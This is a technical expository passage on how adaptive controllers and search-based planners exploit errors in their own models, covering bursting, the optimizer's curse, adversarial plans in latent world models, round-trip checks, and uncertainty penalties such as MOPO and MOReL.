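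For the tank, the danger is that the controller does too little. Suppose it holds K at −1 for a long stretch while measurement noise shifts its estimate from a = 0.8 and b = 0.3 to a = 0.55 and b = 0.05. The new estimate fits the old data equally well, since a − b is still 0.5. With r = 0.25, the next gain the controller computes is about −0.15. The real tank now keeps 92 per cent of each deviation instead of the predicted 54, and the variance of the level rises to about five times what it was. The self-check gains 0.49 nats of evidence per step and needs only about ten steps to reach odds of 100 to 1, but it finds the error only after the controller has begun to behave badly.

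Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives an example without noise. The true system multiplies its output by 1.5 at each step, then adds the input and a constant push of 0.9. The model leaves out the push. With a target of 1, the estimate of the multiplier settles at 2.4 instead of 1.5, because the extra 0.9 accounts for the missing push. The output then stays exactly on target and every prediction is correct.

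The true closed loop multiplies any small disturbance by about −0.9 at each step, while the model predicts that the disturbance will vanish at once. If the constant push missing from the model is a little larger, above about 0.95 with Åström's settings, the resting point becomes unstable and the output starts to swing repeatedly. Each swing dies down because the push matters less when the output is large, so the estimate moves back towards its true value.

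Smaller disturbances do not guarantee smaller bursts. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proves this for a wide class of estimators by constructing a bad case. Suppose an output equals a signal w times an unknown parameter, whose true value is 1, plus a disturbance. For a long time w is at most 0.002 and the disturbance equals 5w. The data are then the same as if the parameter were 6 and there were no disturbance, so the estimate converges to 6. When w jumps to 1, the prediction is wrong by 5, although the disturbance never exceeded 0.01. This is a worst case, since it needs a disturbance that imitates a wrong parameter. Tsakalis adds that the true parameter may itself change while the signal is weak, and that the estimator is "blind" to the change until the signal grows.

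Engineers can limit the drift in several ways. A dead zone stops the updates while predictions are close enough to the measurements. Leakage pulls the estimates towards reference values the engineer chose, which usually makes the estimates less accurate. Hovd and Bitmead apply leakage only in the directions on which the data carry no information. In a simulation of two million steps, their method stopped the drift, but control was about equally good without it, so drift doesn't always end in a burst. These methods keep the model stable but don't make it correct, and in the directions the data don't cover, the estimate is still the engineer's guess.

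### A fallback to a safe controller

The algorithm of Vignola and colleagues includes a trigger for when learning goes wrong. Someone must first supply a gain K₀ that is known to keep the real system stable, though it may be far from the best. The algorithm runs K₀ with added noise for a short warm-up, whose length grows with log T. It then fits a model, computes the certainty-equivalent gain and uses it without further noise, refitting the model at regular intervals. It goes back to K₀ for the rest of the run if any of these things happens:

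- the estimated model admits no valid controller, meaning that the equation for the best gain has no stabilising solution;
- the computed gain is larger than a set limit;
- the state grows beyond a set limit.

These checks catch errors that would make the system unstable. If the tank's model has a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, and inputs are not penalized, the computed gain is −8, which could already exceed the limit. If it didn't, the true coefficient would be 1 − 4 = −3, so the deviation would triple in size at every step and soon cross the limit on the state. A model in which deviations grow on their own and the input has no effect would fail the first check.

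None of the checks catches the model with a = 0.8 and b = 0.3 when r = 0.25. It yields a valid controller with a modest gain, and the level stays close to its target. The same is true of every wrong model in the table above, including the one whose cost is 50% higher than necessary. In the cart simulation, the limits on the gain and the state never took effect in any reported run, even for the controller whose regret grew faster. The rule is meant to limit the cost of rare disasters, so this is not a fault. But the fact that the limits never took effect is evidence only that the system is stable, and is little evidence about whether the model is right.

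The rule also has to be slow to react, because the switch to K₀ is permanent and a false alarm early in the run would cause a loss proportional to the number of steps remaining. Vignola and colleagues therefore set the limits and the warm-up so that, when controller identifiability holds, the chance of failure is at most 1/T². They expect that a later version could return to the learned controller after an alarm.

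The check on the state also works only if there is still time to recover. In the linear systems of the theory, K₀ can bring the state back from any distance, but a real tank may already have overflowed. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) analyses a device that earns more when it runs harder. If the device is worn, running hard also uses up a fixed reserve of heat tolerance. The controller can learn whether the device is worn only by running it, and there is a fixed limit on how much evidence it can gather before a worn device would exhaust its reserve. Suppose this limit is half a nat. To use the full power of a healthy device over T = 1,000,000 steps, with at most a 1/T² chance of ruining a worn one, the controller would need about 28 nats. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the reserve doesn't refill.

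## A planner that searches until its model is wrong

The tank controller can keep its wrong model because it settles on a single gain. A planner that searches is much more likely to encounter its model's errors. It tests hundreds or thousands of possible plans in its world model and carries out the one with the best predicted result. If the model overrates some plans, the planner will probably pick one of them. Carrying out that plan exposes the error, often on the first attempt, but a check beforehand usually finds nothing wrong.

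### The best of many predictions

Suppose a planner compares ten plans that would all turn out equally well. The model's prediction for each plan is the true value plus an error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. Since the plans are equally good, the one with the best prediction is the one with the most favourable error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the planner overrates its choice by about 1.5 standard deviations of the error on average. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives about 2.5 for 100 plans. For 1,000 it is about 3.2, half the expected range given in SAS's *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data*. The model need not be biased for this to happen, since its prediction for a plan picked at random is right on average.

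*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for analysts who rank options by estimated value. The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. For three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. It falls to 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 if they are three apart. These figures come from a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) to the original paper, whose simulation had understated the effect.

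For many normally distributed options, a simple formula gives the share of the winner's predicted lead over the average option that is due to error:

share due to error = E² / (T² + E²)

T is the standard deviation of the true values, and E is the standard deviation of the errors. If T is three times E, error accounts for a tenth of the lead. If they are equal, it accounts for half, and if T is a third of E, it accounts for nine tenths. Once a search has discarded the bad plans, the true values of the remaining plans differ little compared with the errors, so the search chooses among them mostly by error.

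The errors also differ in size. Suppose 90 of 100 equally good plans stay in familiar situations, where the error has a standard deviation of 1, and the other 10 lead into unfamiliar ones, where it is 3. The planner then picks one of those 10 about 90% of the time, even though its objective doesn't favour unfamiliar situations.

Correlation between the errors weakens the effect, because an error that all the plans share does not change their ranking. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the expected overrating is half what it would be with independent errors. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) compared ways of picking the best of eight language model configurations by test score. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score exceeded the true accuracy of the best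 configuration by an average of 3.1 percentage points. When each answered a separate set of eight questions, the excess was 18.9 points, partly because each configuration answered fewer questions.

A planner evaluates all its candidates with the same model, so their errors are probably correlated, which would make the figures for independent errors too high. But many planners generate new candidates close to the earlier winners, and this gives them more chances to find an error than choosing once from a fixed list.

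### Planning with a latent world model

A latent world model predicts a compressed description of what a camera will see. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called the latent state. A predictor takes the current latent state and some actions and returns the next latent state. The user supplies an image of the desired result, and the encoder converts it into a goal latent state. The planner scores each plan by the distance between the last predicted latent state and the goal latent state, where smaller distances are better.

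Many of these systems search for a low-cost plan with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which repeats four steps:

1. It samples a few hundred action sequences from a normal distribution.
2. It runs each sequence through the world model and computes the predicted cost.
3. It keeps the sequences with the lowest predicted costs.
4. It fits a new normal distribution to them, which it uses for the next round of sampling.

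After the last round, the planner carries out the mean of the final distribution.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested this method on world models whose developers had released the trained weights. They ran DINO-WM on the Wall task and LeWM on TwoRoom and Cube. In Wall and TwoRoom, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube to a target. Each plan has 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the models predict one latent state per block. In each of 30 rounds, the planner sampled 300 action sequences and kept the best 30.

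### More search, worse plans

Benchmarks usually report only how an episode ends. Tian and colleagues instead carried out the plan from every round of the search, each time from the same starting position. On Wall, with 148 problems, the success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30. When they let the search run for 60 rounds, the rate fell to 0.28. Meanwhile, the predicted cost kept falling. The success rate fell less on the other two tasks, from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom.

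They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it doesn't. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are images optimised until a classifier confidently mislabels them. Among the problems that a planner's plan solved in at least one round, the adversarial rate is the share that its final plan fails. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems in at least one round, but its final plan failed on 64 of them, a rate of 52%. In all 61 Wall cases where they could compare the successful plan with the failing one, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

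This rate is a demanding measure because it counts every problem that any of the 30 plans solved, including those solved by luck in an early round. The number of solved problems had a net fall of about 25 from the best round to the last, far fewer than 64. But luck alone would not produce the steady decline in success or the widening gap between predicted and true cost.

The formula for the share due to error helps explain the decline. Early in a search, some candidates head for the door and others for the far corner, so most of the difference in their predicted costs is real. Later the candidates are much alike, and the model's errors account for more of the remaining difference. Tian and colleagues measured this on Wall by carrying out 50 candidates from a single round. At round 10, an average of 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs.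 At round 20 the figure was 44%, so most of the predicted difference the planner was using to choose between candidates came from model error.

They tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Some used a third model, JEPA-WM, or a second planner, MPPI, which weights the sampled plans by predicted cost instead of keeping only the best. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

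The high rates on Wall come from a mismatch in the released training data, where the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, so it predicted only half the actual change in position. The search exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success rose to 0.82 and the adversarial rate fell to 5%. The same fine-tuning on the original positions made little difference. Wall is therefore an unusually bad case, but the faulty model's validation loss (its average error on held-out data) was normal, so it did not reveal the problem.

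You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, explain why average error is a poor guide. Let g be the largest gap between predicted and true cost over all the plans that the planner considers. The chosen plan has the lowest predicted cost, which gives a chain of inequalities:

true cost of chosen plan ≤ its predicted cost + g ≤ predicted cost of best plan + g ≤ true cost of best plan + 2g

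The planner therefore loses at most 2g by trusting its model. But g depends on the single plan where the model's error is largest, and that plan may lead far from the training data, while validation loss averages over situations in the data. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) adds that training rewards a model for matching futures that occurred, whereas planning requires it to rank alternatives, most of which never occur.

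A hole, as You et al. define it, is a plan whose cost is low in the model but high in reality. They conclude that only such underestimates of cost matter, but their inequality also includes the amount by which the model overestimates the cost of the best plan. This second kind of error stayed hidden in Sutton's shortcut maze.

More search does not usually make plans worse. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) compared a small search of 5 rounds with 64 samples each against the released setting of 30 rounds with 300. They tested two models on three tasks, and the larger search did better every time. On Push-T, where the agent pushes a block into place, JEPA-WM's success rate with a single plan rose from 12.5% to 67.4%. On Wall, DINO-WM's rose from 16% to 65%, well above the 39% that Tian and colleagues found with the same number of rounds and samples.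 The two groups used different trained copies of DINO-WM, so the faults of a particular copy may matter more than the model's design. Zhang and Li compared only two search sizes, so they would have missed any peak in success between them.

### Why the model's own scores miss the failures

An agent that could recognise its adversarial plans could hand those problems to a mentor. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for recognising such plans. They took problems that CEM had solved at some round and tested whether each score could distinguish later plans that failed from those that still worked. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a random failing plan is scored as more suspicious than a random working one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

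| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |

These scores all depend on the predicted future, and the search has already selected plans whose predicted future looks good. Every plan that survives 30 rounds is predicted to end close to the goal, whether or not it really does. For 95% of the adversarial plans on Cube and all but one on Wall, the predicted end was also as close to the training data as a real image would be.

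Even a score with an AUROC of 0.63 makes a weak trigger. Suppose the scores of failing and working plans follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the hospital sets the threshold so that 10% of working plans go to the mentor. The trigger then catches only about 21% of the failing plans. With an AUROC of 0.51 it catches about 11%, barely more than the 10% it would catch by picking plans at random.

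Scores based on the actions themselves do slightly better on Wall, where many failing plans contain actions larger than any in the training data. The share of such actions has an AUROC of 0.63 on Wall, but at most 0.56 on Cube. Limiting actions to the range of the training data raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52, but slightly lowered it on Cube and TwoRoom. On Cube, only 3% of actions were outside that range before the limit, and the failing plans combine ordinary actions in ways that the model predicts wrongly.

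### Reading the actions back

A plan includes both a predicted outcome and the actions that are supposed to produce it. Tian and colleagues use these actions in what they call the round-trip check. They train a small network on the world model's own training data to estimate the actions between two consecutive latent states. During planning, the network estimates actions from each candidate plan's predicted states, and the planner compares these estimates with the planned actions. If a plan calls for large movements but its predicted states show small ones, the mismatch is large.

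The network estimates only the sum of the five actions in each block. Many different sequences of five steps take an agent from one place to another, so the network cannot infer the individual steps from the states at the start and end of the block. On TwoRoom, the network recovered the sum almost perfectly, while a version that estimated each action did no better than always guessing the average. Penalising mismatches in individual actions would therefore penalise good plans for details that the states do not determine.

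The planner adds the mismatch to its cost:

adjusted cost = predicted cost + λ × mismatch

Rescaling the weight λ in every round keeps the spread of the two terms in a fixed proportion. With this change, success on Wall after 30 rounds rose from 0.39 to 0.76, close to the 0.82 that the model reached after fine-tuning on corrected positions. The adversarial rate fell from 52% to 10%. The check added between 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time. Stopping the search early gave a success rate of only 0.56, even at the best round. Penalizing disagreement among five predictors, which steers the planner away from uncertain states, gave 0.61.

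The planner only has to compare candidate plans for the same problem, so the check improves planning even when it can't be used to judge whether a given plan is bad. Here is an invented example with two problems and λ = 0.5.

| Problem | Plan | Predicted cost | Mismatch | Adjusted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 1 | Fails | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Works | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
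| 2 | Fails | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

No threshold on the mismatch separates working plans from failing ones, because the failing plan in problem 1 has a smaller mismatch than the working plan in problem 2. A trigger based on the mismatch would therefore make mistakes. But within each problem, the working plan has the lower adjusted cost. This happens when the failing plan's extra mismatch, multiplied by λ, exceeds its advantage in predicted cost. In both problems, the first quantity is 0.15 and the second is 0.05.

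The full results show where the check helps. The adversarial rate is for the planner without the check, and the success figures are for the planner's final plan.

| Model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 | +0.31 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 | +0.37 |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 | +0.04 |
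| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 | +0.38 |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 | +0.10 |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 | +0.15 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 | +0.04 |
| LeWM, PushT | CEM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 | −0.01 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 | +0.04 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 | −0.06 |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 | −0.15 |
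| DINO-WM, PushT | CEM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 | −0.04 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 | −0.08 |

All seven planners with a high adversarial rate did better with the check, five of them by a statistically significant amount. The gain on Reacher was small, probably because its actions are torques on an arm's joints, and the effects of these torques do not simply add up. Five of the six planners with a low rate did worse with the check. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring the adversarial rate on about 50 problems, and not adding the check to planners with a low rate.

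Once the planner's objective includes the mismatch, the search selects plans for a small mismatch as well as a good predicted outcome. A small mismatch is then weaker evidence that the chosen plan will work than it would be if the search had ignored the mismatch.

### Checks before and after execution

The round-trip check runs before execution, so it adds no new observations of the world. It can show that a plan doesn't fit its predicted future, but not that the prediction is true. In the fire-door example, the hospital robot's model predicts that the door will be shut and the robot will wait in front of it. Those states fit the planned actions, so the check would not reveal that the model has the wrong odds for the door.

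Research on world action models, which generate a robot's actions and an imagined future together, uses similar names for both kinds of check. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) infers the robot's motion from the imagined future and compares it with the generated actions, including commands such as closing the gripper. This check can be done before the robot moves. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) measures "action-state consistency" by carrying out the actions and comparing the predicted observations with the real ones. *PhyLatent* (2026) makes the same distinction for planners in its analysis of failed Cube runs, where it compares the cost the model predicted for a plan with the cost computed from the image the simulator reached.

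Checking results against predictions after execution quickly exposes model errors that a planner exploits. Suppose the model in effect gives each plan a 95% chance of success, but only 39% succeed. Each attempt provides about 1.2 nats of evidence against the model on average, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about four plans. If a planner that searches widely keeps getting the results it predicted, that is good evidence that its model has no large errors in the region it can search. But the check can't detect a problem until a plan has failed, and that failure may already have caused damage.

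Many systems compromise by carrying out only the start of a plan, then observing the result and planning again. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports that observing the real outcome after each step, rather than planning from imagined states alone, raised success from 36% to 52% with thirty-step plans and from 23% to 30% with five-step plans. Zhang and Li saw success rise from 77% to 91% on PointMaze with JEPA-WM. Replanning corrects the agent's estimate of where it is but leaves the model unchanged, so the next search can exploit the same error. It can also hide the error from engineers, because an agent that recovers from a bad plan still counts as a success.

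A latent planner can predict an outcome correctly and still misjudge how close that outcome is to the goal, so even comparing predicted and real observations would miss some failures. Zhang and Li tested this by ranking candidates on the latent states they actually reached instead of the predicted ones. They scored each ranking by regret, where 0 means always choosing the best candidate and 1 means doing no better than chance. For JEPA-WM, using the real outcomes cut regret from 0.61 to 0.06 on PointMaze, but only from 0.58 to 0.53 on Push-T.

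*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) replaced the learned predictor with the simulator. With the simulator's perfect predictions, the paper's planning method succeeded 7 to 24 percentage points more often on Cube and PushT, but planning with the standard distance succeeded 5 to 8 points less often on TwoRoom. To detect this kind of error, an agent has to check whether it completed the task as well as whether its predictions came true.

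### Policies ranked in the wrong order

These experiments concern a few models and tasks. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks in general when a model can mislead a planner. It compares the true environment with a model of it, using the value J of a policy, which is its expected total reward when later rewards count for less. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

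J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

A model is exploitable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order, whether it overrates a bad policy or underrates a good one. For instance, if the west corridor is really faster on average, the hospital robot's model is exploitable even though the robot never acts on an overestimate.

The main theorem is that nearly every imperfect model is exploitable. The exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and cases where every policy has the same value. The theorem also requires the set of policies to contain at least one policy along with all those that choose actions with slightly different probabilities. The set of all policies that depend only on the current state meets this condition. The set of nearly optimal policies does too, so discarding the bad policies does not prevent exploitation.

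The proof is based on small changes to a policy. Suppose a change raises the policy's value in the model but lowers it in reality. Then a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. A model can avoid this only if, at every policy, the same changes are improvements in the model and in reality. The paper proves that such a model ranks all policies correctly.

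Since small mistakes in ranking may not matter, the paper also asks when large ones are impossible. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let ε be the tolerance. A model is ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, it prefers one by more than ε while in reality the other is better by more than ε. Let δ be the model's largest error, meaning the most by which it misjudges the probability of any set of next states, over all situations and actions. No such pair exists as long as the planning horizon is at most

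H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

The horizon H is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For an error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11 and γ is about 0.91. Planning about ten times as far with the same tolerance requires a model a hundred times as accurate, since an error of 0.0001 gives a horizon of 101.

The formula is exact for the worst case, which has two actions. The agent starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In reality, one action keeps it there, while the other has a 1% chance of sending it to a state where it gets no reward from then on. The model swaps the two actions. At a horizon of 11, always taking the safe action is worth 11 and always taking the risky one is worth 10. The model's value for each choice therefore differs from the true value by exactly 1, which is the tolerance.

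A planner can still lose more than ε within the safe horizon, because the guarantee only rules out pairs on which both preferences exceed ε. Suppose the model gives both actions a 1% chance of the bad state, when the true chances are 0% and 2%. The model's preference is then zero, and a planner that happens to choose the second action earns 9.2 instead of 11.

An agent also cannot work out its own safe horizon from its experience, because δ is the largest error over all actions, including those it has never tried. The hospital robot's model is wrong by 0.4 about the fire door, so with a tolerance of 1 its safe horizon is at most 2.6 steps. If the robot estimated δ from its trips east, it would get a much smaller error and a much longer horizon.

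The theorem proves that a wrongly ranked pair of policies exists, but a planner may never have to choose between them, and the difference between them may be tiny. It therefore does not show that planners typically choose badly. The guarantee is also conservative for most models. In the paper's two exploitable examples, with a horizon of 10, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula's upper limits were 8.8 and 8.5. The proofs also cover only finite numbers of states and actions, whereas latent states are continuous. The models that Tian and colleagues tested were all imperfect, yet with DINO-WM on PushT and PointMaze, the final plan solved every problem that an earlier plan had solved.

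## Two repairs for model exploitation, and what each does to later checks

When a planner exploits an error in its model, engineers can correct the model or keep the planner away from the error. Either repair can stop the bad plans, but the choice affects what a self-check can detect afterwards. A simulated robot with a ball and a cup shows the difference.

### The ball that went through the cup

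In the ball-in-cup task, a robot must move a cup so that a ball hanging from it on a string swings up and lands inside. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to predict this motion, using 500 recorded episodes that ranged from random movements to expert play. A planner then used CEM to choose actions based on the networks' predictions for the next 0.75 seconds. It often tried to pull the ball into the cup through the solid bottom.

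The networks had learned about collisions. On recorded movements, they correctly predicted that the ball would hit the cup, and only the planner's search found actions for which they predicted it would pass through. The ball's motion changes abruptly on contact, so a small prediction error at that moment can put the predicted ball on the wrong side of the cup.

Lutter and colleagues measured exploitation as the reward the planner predicted minus the reward it obtained. The planner rarely overestimated the reward when it used the true simulator as its model. It often did with learned models, although the most common gap for ball in cup was still zero. The worst case was a simulated human body. The planner found actions that made the body float in mid-air, and it overestimated the reward at almost every step.

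Average prediction error did not indicate how well a model would work for planning. On the ball-in-cup task, only models with a coarse time step earned a high reward, even though their error was about ten times that of models with finer steps. The planner needs a model in which the cup is solid, but it can catch the ball without knowing the exact path of every bounce. Averaging the predicted reward over an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same data, doubled the reward on this task but did not stop the planner from exploiting the model's errors.

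### Running the plan and retraining

The first repair lets the planner make its mistake and uses the result as training data:

1. The planner finds the best plan under the current model.
2. The robot carries out the plan and records what happens.
3. Engineers add the record to all the earlier data.
4. They retrain the model on the combined data and return to the first step.

In the cup example, the second step records the ball bouncing off the bottom in the exact situation where the model predicted it would pass through. The next search may find a different flaw, so the loop usually has to run many times.

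The idea comes from imitation learning. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) considered a learner that copies an expert. One mistake can take the learner into situations the expert never demonstrated, where it makes more mistakes. If it errs on 0.1 per cent of the expert's situations, it can average up to 10 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes. Their method, DAgger (dataset aggregation), has the expert label the situations the learner itself reaches, then retrains the learner on all the data so far.

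Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same loop to world models. They first showed that when engineers collect data only once, the possible loss grows with the model's average error multiplied by the ratio of how often the new policy visits a situation to how often that situation appears in the data. If the policy spends 10 per cent of its time in a situation that makes up 0.1 per cent of the data, the ratio is 100. If the situation never appears in the data, the possible loss has no limit.

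In their loop, half of each new batch comes from running the current policy, which removes that ratio from the guarantee. The other half comes from a separate source of exploration, such as an expert's demonstrations. Both halves are necessary because the policy's own data correct the model where it overrates an option, like the closed path in Sutton's blocking maze, but would never reveal an underrated option, like his shortcut.

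The guarantee doesn't require the true environment to be among the candidate models. If some candidate fits the pooled data well, the loop finds a policy nearly as good as any that the exploration data cover. So if the policy stays poor despite good exploration and a competent planner, no candidate fits the data, and the misspecification shows up as a training error that stays high.

### Retraining latent world models

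*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) applies the loop to DINO-WM, one of the latent models that Tian and colleagues tested. The paper's planner starts with random actions and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that most reduces the predicted distance to the goal. It is much faster than CEM, but it too can end up with actions whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly.

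The researchers compared two ways of retraining. One, Online World Modeling, takes the start and end of a recorded trajectory and has the planner find actions that lead from one to the other. It then runs those actions in a simulator and trains the model on the states the simulator produces. The researchers used between 500 and 6,000 such runs per task.

Adversarial World Modeling uses recorded steps and doesn't run any plans. It slightly shifts a step's latent state and action in the direction that most increases the model's prediction error, then trains the model to predict the recorded next state from the shifted pair. The table gives success rates in per cent for the gradient-based planner.

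| Training | Planning | Push-T | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Once | 54 | 24 | 10 |
| Online | Once | 52 | 14 | 18 |
| Adversarial | Once | 82 | 70 | 34 |
| Original | Repeated | 76 | 68 | 80 |
| Online | Repeated | 76 | 88 | 80 |
| Adversarial | Repeated | 92 | 94 | 94 |

The online form clearly helped only on PointMaze, and only when the planner replanned as it went. With CEM and replanning, it raised success slightly, from 90 to 96 per cent on PointMaze and from 82 to 90 on Wall. With only about 50 attempts per task, differences of a few points are weak evidence.

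The adversarial form helped on every task, but the improvement may not have come from finding the errors the planner had been exploiting. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that the method also smooths the predicted cost, which makes good plans easier to find by small adjustments. The method adds no new observations, and it assumes that a slightly different state or action leads to the same result. That assumption fails at the rim of the cup, where a slight change in the swing determines whether the ball goes in.

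The online form does produce new observations, but someone has to run the planner's bad plans to get them. This takes only computing time in a simulator, but on a real robot each bad plan is a physical failure.

### Penalising uncertainty

The second repair is for cases where engineers have a fixed set of data and can't safely collect more. Two methods from 2020 are the standard examples. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the predicted reward:

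penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, u(s, a) is an estimate of how wrong the model may be there, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If u is at least as large as the model's true error everywhere, and λ is large enough, then

true value of a policy ≥ its value in the penalised model

The penalised value is therefore a lower bound on the true value. But the proof can require a very large λ. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, λ is 99, so an error of 0.01 in the model's probabilities reduces the reward for that step by 0.99, almost the maximum.

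Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a cut-off instead. A detector marks each combination of state and action as known or unknown, and the planner's model becomes

next state = HALT if (s, a) is unknown, and the learned prediction otherwise

reward in HALT = −κ

HALT is an imaginary state that the agent can never leave, and κ is a large number, so any plan that enters unfamiliar states has a very low predicted return. This reverses R-max, whose imaginary state gives the highest possible reward. Yu and colleagues point out that their softer penalty allows a few risky steps, as long as the policy then returns to familiar states.

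Kidambi and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their agent does at least about as well as the policy that collected the data. How close it is guaranteed to get to the best policy depends on how soon that policy would take an unknown action. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so total values span 200 units. The guarantee then allows a loss of about 181 units if the best policy takes its first unknown action after 10 steps, and about 10 units if it does so after 300. More data from the same behaviour won't reduce this loss unless they cover the unknown actions.

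Both ideas are still in use. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the penalised reward as the generic form of model-based learning from fixed data. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts it to a different policy-training algorithm and applies it to real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different kind of model but ends imagined runs when they enter unreliable regions, much as MOReL does.

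### What the self-check can still find

In an example with invented numbers, the cup robot chooses between two plans. It scores each one as the predicted chance of catching the ball minus u, with λ = 1.

| Plan | True chance | Predicted chance | u | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing the ball over the rim | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Pull it through the bottom | 0 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

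Without a penalty, the robot pulls. The ball hits the bottom of the cup, and the self-check records a predicted 0.95 chance of success and a failure. The model gave failure a probability of only 0.05, so this single result favours a model with a solid cup by 20 to 1, and a second failure makes it 400 to 1. After retraining, the robot swings instead, but by then it has missed one or two catches and perhaps broken a cup.

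With the penalty, the robot swings from the start. Over 1,000 attempts it catches the ball about 800 times, as predicted. The self-check therefore finds no evidence against the model, and a trigger based on the reward gap never calls anyone. But the model still gives pulling, the impossible plan, a 95 per cent chance of success. If an engineer later halves λ to make the robot less cautious, swinging scores 0.79 and pulling scores 0.80, so the robot goes back to pulling.

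Both robots' predictions end up matching their results, but the match is stronger evidence that the retrained robot's model is accurate. That robot picks the plan with the highest prediction, and the prediction comes true, so any remaining overestimates are too small to change its choice. The penalised robot's results give no evidence about the plans its penalty ruled out. Similarly, the hospital robot that always goes east learns nothing about the west corridor, though it avoids that corridor because of its own model rather than a penalty.

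Engineers can recover part of the signal by logging the plans that the penalty rejects. In the log, they could find a plan with a predicted chance of 0.95 that the robot never ran. They would then know which prediction to check, though not whether it was wrong.

### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

The penalty is only as reliable as u. Yu and colleagues assume in their proof that u is never smaller than the model's true error, but in their experiments they estimate u from the variance that the networks predict. Checking the assumption would require knowing the true error where there are no data.

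Many methods use disagreement within an ensemble. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes MOReL's practical detector as treating an action as unknown if the networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold. But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Suppose they nearly agree that the ball passes through the cup, so that u for the second plan is 0.05 instead of 0.30. The plan then scores 0.90 and the robot pulls, just as it would without a penalty.

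That failure at least exposes the error, whereas an estimate of u that is too high goes undetected. Suppose the robot could also use a faster swing that works 95 per cent of the time, but the model predicts a 0.90 chance of success, with u of 0.30. The swing's score is then 0.60, so the robot never tries it and makes 0.15 fewer catches per attempt than it could, for as long as it runs.

There is some sign of this excess caution. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that well-calibrated uncertainty and a well-chosen λ should in theory allow only safe improvements, but that in practice MOPO often fails to reach expert level even when the data include expert behaviour.

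### Cautious in imagination, curious in reality

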